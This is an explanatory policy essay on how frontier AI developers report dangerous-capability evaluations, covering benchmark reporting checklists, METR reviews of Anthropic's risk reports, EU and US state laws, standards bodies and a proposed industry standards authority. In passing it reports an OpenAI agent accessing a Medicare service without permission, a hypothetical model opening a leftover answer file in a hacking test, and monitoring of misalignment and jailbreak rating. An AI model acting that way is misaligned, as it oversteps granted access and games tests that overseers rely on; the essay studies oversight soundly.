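STREAM, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, came out in August 2025. Two months later, three of its authors, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, used it to score model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or had published too little about biology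 and chemistry to score.

For most evaluations, two of the three researchers applied the criteria separately. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies' safety teams to challenge the scores. They still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of the scores.

No more than 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to one evaluation. The table shows the best-documented evaluation in each report.

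| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Best treatment of each criterion in any of the three | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The last row describes a hypothetical report that combines the best of all three, which would still fully satisfy only eight criteria. Reporting was also uneven within a single document, in which OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

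Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work. Google DeepMind reported a margin of error for its score but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no margin of error.

The missing expert scores made a real difference to readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so anyone could see that it had improved but not whether the result was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The comparison is a little unfair to the virologists, who had taken a harder version of their test than the model had.)

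OpenAI's o3 report shows how a small change in a test can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version of a virology test, built by SecureBio, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. On that version o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI broke no rule, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out.

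None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They contained no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Reed and colleagues think developers could publish one question with the pathogen's name removed, which would reveal little to an attacker and leave the other questions secret.

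The three reports appeared between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether developers report better with a checklist. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but three documents on one subject are too few to establish a trend.

### Who tested the model, and on what terms

A reader also needs to know who ran a test, what access they had and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report on nine items, giving 0 points if the report did not cover the item, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it comprehensively.

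| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Independent review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 |

The reports described the tests much better than they described the evaluators. Seventeen of the 20 contained nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, including all seven by outside evaluators such as METR and the UK institute. Thirteen contained nothing about the evaluators' access and resources. AEF-1, the later standard on evaluators' independence, addresses both gaps.

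Reports from one company could differ as much as reports from rival companies. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 points per item, although the company presumably had the same information about its methods each time.

Staufer and colleagues scored reports only on thoroughness, so a team that said nobody had reviewed its work and justified this would earn full marks for the item on review. They also found that most of the 21 governance frameworks they reviewed gave little guidance on rigorous reporting, so developers would have had few rules to follow.

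### Grading whole companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, disclosure of elicitation methods and outside testing. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

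The grades make it easy to see which companies report least, but they are too coarse to compare similar companies. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so one might give the most weight to uplift studies and another to outside testing. Individual grades are confidential, so readers see only the average. Not every expert graded every area.

The Institute also relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies told it. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful company that published little could get the same grade as a careless one.

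Some indicators measure cooperation with the graders or agreement with a policy. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company completed the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could explain all its tests fully and still lose marks for not endorsing the call.

The Index does contain weak evidence that regulation affects what companies publish. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though some might have done so anyway. But the new frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision, details a reader would need to compare the companies' thresholds.

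### What it takes to check one report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that tries to reconstruct the report's argument. The report covers three threats: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, several of which have subclaims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The support for this claim includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and its tests of the models themselves.

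Breaking the argument into steps helps a patient reader find the weakest one. But a rival with a different argument would have different steps, so readers could not compare the two reports claim by claim. Comparing Anthropic's report with its previous one is also complicated, because the company changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons after the earlier report.

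METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May 2026, it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer choices, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

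A developer can be right about the risk even if its report gives readers weak evidence for that conclusion. A regulator who compared only the reports' conclusions could not tell a well-supported rating of "very low" from one that was correct by luck.

In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

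Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, because it used only the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and was based on much more access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

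*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report described AI's effect on the speed of its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

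When developers report only whether a result is above or below a threshold, different results can look the same. If one developer's figure is 1.97 and another's is 1.2, both can truthfully report "less than 2". Requiring developers to give the central estimate and its range would remove much of the ambiguity, even if each chose its own way to calculate them.

METR received information from Anthropic for 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but still could not say precisely how much faster Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of the team estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been before, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

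Outsiders can't check this judgement properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

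### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice while standards bodies work on the law's technical standards. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to send a model report to the EU's AI Office, normally before it puts the model on the market.

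The report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risk. The developer must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human performance where that applies. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

The code doesn't name any tests that developers must run, but their tests must meet three conditions. The invented hacking test with 40 practice networks shows what each condition would rule out.

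| Condition | What it means | How the hacking test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a mistake in method | The builders left an answer file on the machine, and the model opened it |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test | Real companies' networks have defences that the practice networks lack |
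| Reproducibility | Others who use the same materials and methods get consistent results | The developer didn't record the harness or the budget |

A test that meets all three conditions may still not be comparable with another developer's test, but checking for the conditions would reveal many of the faults that made the safety institutes' scores differ in their joint tests.

The code also covers much of what the three reports from 2025 lacked. Random samples would show what the questions were like, and an account of elicitation would show how hard the developer had tried to draw out the model's capabilities. However, this information goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could therefore become much better at comparing models while everyone else still had to rely on incomplete reports.

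California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must explain how it uses national and international standards, but doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

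Developers in California may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a developer had redacted honestly, but that would be little help to someone deciding today whether to trust the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

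| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Is the method prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Full evaluation results, methods and random samples | The AI Office, with a public summary where needed | No set tests, but conditions on quality |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | The public, with some reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
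| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and critical incidents | The public, with incidents going to the state | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public, with an independent auditor checking | No |

None of these rules requires developers to run the same tests. The European code comes closest to a full reporting standard, while the American laws let companies decide much more. In California, one developer could comply with a few paragraphs on each risk and another with 186 pages.

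### Why let companies choose the method?

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this freedom. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence so that lawmakers can write better rules later. It lets companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design safety practices and relies on government to check them.

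The idea of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Soon after SB 53 passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

Like Cotra's case for experimenting first, the argument is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is weaker where experts already agree. Several more years of evidence aren't needed to establish that a report should give the budget, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Developers can also be free to design their own tests and still describe them precisely.

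Singer, Ziosi and colleagues leave room for more detailed reporting. They list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices that California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They also think the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. (Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, which the report discloses.)

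California may so far rely more on trusting developers than on checking their compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, adds that the final bill dropped the attorney general's power to make further rules. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature, which would have to pass them. The state therefore can't quickly issue a better reporting form if developers' first reports can't be compared.

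### Audits against a company's own promises

Illinois's audits could supply some of the missing verification. METR's reviews suggest that a good auditor might catch problems such as a miscounted survey answer or monitoring that appears stronger in public information than in non-public information. An auditor can also read material that a company can't safely publish. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence, and METR assessed both the report's argument and its redactions.

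Whether audits make developers easier to compare depends on what the auditors measure them against. If auditors check each developer only against its own framework, a developer could fail despite testing more thoroughly than one that passes. In a hypothetical case, Developer A promises to give its model 10 million tokens per attempt on hacking tests and does so, so it passes. Developer B promises 100 million but runs short of time and stops at 60 million, so it fails even though it gave its model six times as many tokens per attempt as Developer A did.

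The same incentive exists without auditors, because SB 53 holds companies to the commitments they publish, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. There are already signs of this, though other explanations are possible. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, and some cited competition as the reason.

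A few common minimum requirements would reduce the problem. Auditors could check every developer against the same minimum, then report separately whether each one had kept its own stricter promises. They could also state the important facts next to each verdict, so that a reader comparing "passed, 10 million tokens" with "failed, 60 million tokens" would know which developer had made the greater effort.

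Cotra's objection that claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify applies to these audits too. An audit that only checked a developer's existing claims would also miss questions the developer had never asked. The auditors in Illinois will have more to check where a framework contains a clear promise, such as a commitment to run a certain test before each release.

### One report or several?

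A developer that operates in Europe and all three states could in principle write one full account of its evaluations and draw every required document from it. This would resemble the common structure for drug applications. The three state laws are similar, partly because SB 53 inspired the other two, so one public report may satisfy most of their requirements. The AI Office requires a longer, confidential version.

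So far, companies have tended to add documents. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models and separate risk reports that cover several models. It also has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

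A company with two frameworks can keep ambitious goals in one document without facing penalties for missing them, which is better than deleting the goals. But readers then have to work out which promises are binding. A comparison between companies could be very misleading if it set one company's aspirations against another's legal minimum.

Separate reports can also help expose mistakes. If a developer tells the AI Office that a model solved 60% of its hacking tasks but publishes a figure of 25% in California, someone should ask why. The reason might be innocent, such as a different way of counting repeated attempts. The report to the AI Office is confidential, so the regulators would have to compare the figures themselves, and each would need to know exactly which model version and test the other's figure referred to. A shared identification number for every evaluation run would make that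 easy and cost almost nothing.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are harder to combine. New York will allow 72 hours and California generally allows 15 days, while the European code sets limits of two to 15 days depending on the harm. A company can meet every deadline by working to the shortest, but its first report will then contain less information than one written after two weeks of investigation. Unless the company updates every regulator, the regulators may have different accounts of the same event.

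Congress could replace the state rules with a single federal one. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, and he doubts it was clearly better than passing nothing. One federal report would be easier to read than three state ones, but readers still couldn't compare the tests behind it if the federal rule required no more detail than SB 53 does now.

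## Whether standards bodies can keep pace, and who controls them

A law that requires only a summary leaves someone else to decide what the summary should include. Standards bodies could decide this, but the established ones usually take years to finish a document, and the new one that AI companies are planning would answer to those companies.

### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies. Each has one vote and sends experts, many of them from companies. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a similar joint committee, JTC 21.

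| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote for 12 weeks, and several must promise to send experts | A member or the European Commission asks for a standard, and the members agree to write it |
| Drafting | Experts write a draft, and national bodies usually comment for at least 8 weeks | Experts write a draft or start from an ISO/IEC text |
| National comment and ballot | 12 weeks. Two thirds of participating members must approve, with at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, with votes weighted by country |
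| Final vote | 8 weeks, yes or no | 8 weeks, yes or no |
| Publication | Countries may adopt the standard or ignore it | Members must adopt it and withdraw national standards that conflict with it |

An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years, most of which goes to drafting and settling objections. The votes and comment periods alone normally add up to 40 weeks. A committee can skip the first round of comments and sometimes the final vote, which cuts the minimum to 24 weeks.

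SC 42 began its standard on AI terms and concepts in 2018 and published it in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, followed in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can be certified under it without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The subcommittee is also writing a series on testing, with a part on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The series covers general methods for all kinds of AI systems and includes no test of whether a model can hack a network or help someone make a pathogen. NIST's "zero draft" on testing is meant to give the international committees a text to start from. But NIST describes it as an overarching framework that helps people design their own tests for particular systems, so even if the committees adopted it, developers would still choose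 the tasks.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, due by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline. The draft on quality management was the first to reach the national comment stage, on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month the two bodies adopted emergency measures that assigned the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and let any draft that passed its first ballot skip the final vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

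None of this work covers frontier safety evaluations. The Commission's request concerns "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on its code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The experts started in September 2024 and published the code in July 2025, two months late but much faster than the formal standards process.

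Delays in writing a standard can also delay a law that depends on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Opponents of such a law therefore have a reason to slow down the committee writing the standard.

### Faster routes

A government agency can publish guidance without a vote. NIST released its draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but it seems not to have published a final version by early December. It also seems not to have finalized an earlier draft on the misuse of AI models, which it first published in July 2024. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) shows a second draft of it open for comment until March 2025.

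This may matter less than it appears, because people can use a draft. The Network's July 2026 guidance builds on AI 800-2 and cites the January draft. A final version becomes important when a law or contract refers to the document, because a company needs to know which wording it must follow.

The Network published its first guidance 20 months after its founding in November 2024, but most of the progress came at the end. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices on 13 February. The guidance followed five months later.

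The members moved quickly partly because they left hard questions open, including two that a standard for frontier safety evaluations would need to answer. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists both: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm, and how to test a complete AI system instead of a model on its own.

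| Route | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC terms and concepts | 2018 | Published in July 2022 | About 4 years |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Request in May 2023 | Aim of late 2026 | About 3½ years |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | Published in July 2025 | About 9 months |
| The Network's guidance | San Diego meeting, December 2025 | Published in July 2026 | About 7 months |
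| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft, January 2026 | Apparently still a draft in December | More than 10 months |

Evaluation practice changes faster than any of these. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months, so a three-year process could outlast seven such recommendations in a row. METR expanded its task set in January 2026 and by May was warning that its longest measurements were unreliable. A body that had to vote on each set of tasks would often approve tests that were already too easy.

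### Which parts can wait for a committee

A standard can leave out the things that change quickly. ISO's members voted on the rules for its country codes, and a small maintenance agency applies them, so South Sudan had a code the month after it became independent in July 2011. A standard for AI evaluations could likewise set the rules for choosing, checking and retiring tasks, and let a maintenance team replace tasks as needed.

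Readers would then need to know which tasks a model was tested on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers that distinguish significant design changes from small adjustments and bug fixes. Old and new scores might still be roughly comparable after a move from version 2.1 to 2.2, but readers would know that they probably weren't after a move to version 3.

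How to build a test is another subject that changes slowly. In August 2026, NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to develop their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Guidance like NIST's could stay useful for years, but it would improve developers' tests without making their results easier to compare.

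Reporting rules also go out of date more slowly than tasks, because readers will always want to know the budget and the number of attempts. But they still need updating, since a reporting form from 2022 would probably have had no line for whether the model suspected it was being tested. AISI wants good practice to come before formal standards, which seems the right order while people are still learning how to measure something.

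### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have responded to slow standards by planning a body of their own. They were already discussing it before Amodei called for coordinated testing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, the news agency AFP reported. By 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. The body does not seem to have launched publicly by early December.

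According to 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the proposed SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

The founders took FINRA as their model, but so far the plan lacks the features that give FINRA its power.

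| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public | Undecided |
| Who supervises it | The SEC, which approves its rules and hears appeals | No government body |
| What it can do to a member | Fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | Not set out |

As things stand, a developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave, whereas a broker can't leave FINRA without giving up its business.

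The founders first wanted a body more like FINRA. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order to create it. 李 reports that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, while Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before the government got more involved.

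Five days after the news about SAFA, Meta and Nvidia joined its three founders and xAI in signing the White House's voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered, including who would set the standard for the auditors. SAFA could do that, and Meta and Nvidia may object less to a voluntary scheme than to a federal one, as their signing suggests.

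It is also unclear how SAFA would share the work with CAISI, the US government's centre. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their earlier agreements. So CAISI already tests models from all three of SAFA's founders. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more, but the group had not decided whether SAFA should run any itself.

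NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. SAFA would duplicate less work if it left those tests to CAISSI and focused on incident reports, auditors and tests for loss of control.

### Capturing the tests and capturing the rules

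Regulators and standards bodies can come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. The founders asked for federal oversight first, which partly answers the concern, but a body without oversight could still favour them.

Companies could capture the tests by steering a standards body towards tasks and harnesses that suit their own models, or towards a pass mark they can all meet. They could also capture the rules about who has to take the tests, and good tests would not prevent that.

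Suppose three AI companies found a standards body, and their models score between 75 and 80 on the benchmark that decides which models count as frontier, while an open model from a small company scores 60. Preparing for the full evaluation costs $4 million. If the founders set the minimum score for evaluation at 70, nobody evaluates the open model, even if it is dangerous. If they set it at 55, the small company pays a fifth of its $20 million revenue, while a founder with $40 billion in revenue pays 0.01%. The founders could defend either minimum on safety grounds, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had chosen it to protect the public or to burden a competitor.

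Critics of SAFA have a similar worry. According to 李, the working group does not expect Meta or many open-model developers to face the first evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would then become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers would be bound by rules they had no part in writing. Hassabis's plan partly answers this objection by exempting smaller models, but the exemption doesn't help a small company whose model reaches the frontier.

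Capture of the tests is easier to detect than capture of the rules, because an outsider can run different tests on the same models and compare the conclusions. Detecting capture of the rules requires testing the models that the rules leave out. Open models can be tested without the developer's cooperation, and NIST lists CAISSI evaluations of several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISSI could also evaluate any open model just below SAFA's limit.

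The choice of staff matters too. The working group's possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISSI. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. Barnes and Christiano know far more about these evaluations than most candidates would. But SAFA might have to accredit METR and judge OpenAI's models, so it would need strict rules on when an adviser must step aside.

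Formal procedures offer some protection against capture, but a determined company can still gain influence within them. In December 2006 the industry group Ecma submitted Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, to ISO and IEC through a fast-track process that goes almost straight to a ballot. The specification was more than 6,000 pages long. In Sweden, a large group of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee shortly before its vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes. The Swedish body annulled its vote. The format narrowly failed the international ballot in September 2007, then passed in April 2008 after revisions.

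### Public control

CAISI is a government body whose remit includes protecting American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring that the US dominates international standards, so other countries might reasonably hesitate to rely on its tests. NIST also does not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so outsiders may never learn whose objections changed the text.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects to a regulator that the White House controls and wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead. The proposal is attractive, but an independent body still needs money and access to models. If both come from the companies, it has the same problem as the evaluators, who want to be invited back.

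Australia has chosen public control. In November 2026, its government announced a new AI regulator and plans to require outside evaluation of models, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government was responding to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare statistics service without permission. Australia has no leading AI developer, so it has less reason to be lenient with developers but also less influence over whether they share models before release.

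Public bodies can at least hold the test questions. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases, and that NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because there are few datasets so far. If SAFA set the reporting rules and a public body held the questions, neither would control the whole evaluation.

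### Competition law

Competitors who agree on a standard can easily break competition law, and whether they do depends heavily on how they reach agreement. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe for buildings. They won by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their actions, even though they had followed the association's rules.

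Self-regulators face the same risk when they exclude someone. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas dealer and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the exchange was not exempt from antitrust law when it acted without giving the dealer a hearing. Courts later protected some self-regulation by securities firms from antitrust claims because the SEC supervised it.

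SAFA would have no such supervisor. A 2004 American law limits the damages that standards organisations can face if their procedures are open and balanced, but it does not protect the companies that take part. The European Commission's guidelines most readily allow standards that anyone can help write and nobody has to follow. But a safety standard does little good if the most reckless company can ignore it.

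The powers that would make SAFA effective are also the most likely to get it into legal trouble. Publishing a test carries little legal risk, but an agreement among the three founders that no cloud company should host a model that failed the test would carry a lot. An agreement to slow down together might carry even more, since it limits what customers can buy. Government supervision would help with both, which is probably the best practical argument for reviving the federal version.

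### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a standards group of sorts in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum brings members' experts together and publishes what they agree on, but it doesn't test models or punish anyone. SAFA's planners want a body with more power. One person who has worked with the Forum doubts that another organisation will solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

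The Forum's newest work is more specific than most of its earlier documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks that defeat a model's protections against hacking. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak adds for an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Assessors can then use the same scale for a jailbreak that unlocks expert help but takes a specialist weeks to find and a weaker one that anybody could copy from a website.

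This is a common format for a narrow problem, and staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed it. Companies could agree on it partly because it helps them decide which flaw to fix first and doesn't block anyone's product. SAFA would need agreement on rules that might block products.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Every standards body should run this kind of check before it asks anyone to rely on its format.

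### Evidence of speed and independence

Speed is fairly easy to measure. For each faulty or leaked task, a standards body could publish when somebody first reported the problem and when it withdrew the task. It could also publish the best models' scores on its tests. If several score above 90%, the tests are saturated and the body is too slow, however often it issues new versions.

A 2026 NIST report sketches a way to judge whether an AI standard achieves its goals, which include public trust, more competition and less harm. For safety evaluations, reducing harm would mean catching dangers that developers' own tests missed. The hidden-skills experiment described earlier would measure this.

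Independence is harder to show from results, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose later evidence reveals that ten of the founders' models and ten from other companies had dangerous abilities, and that the body had flagged only five of the founders' models but nine of the others. Even an unbiased body that flagged 14 of the 20 would, by chance, produce a gap at least this large in the founders' favour about 7% of the time. Collecting even this much evidence could take years.

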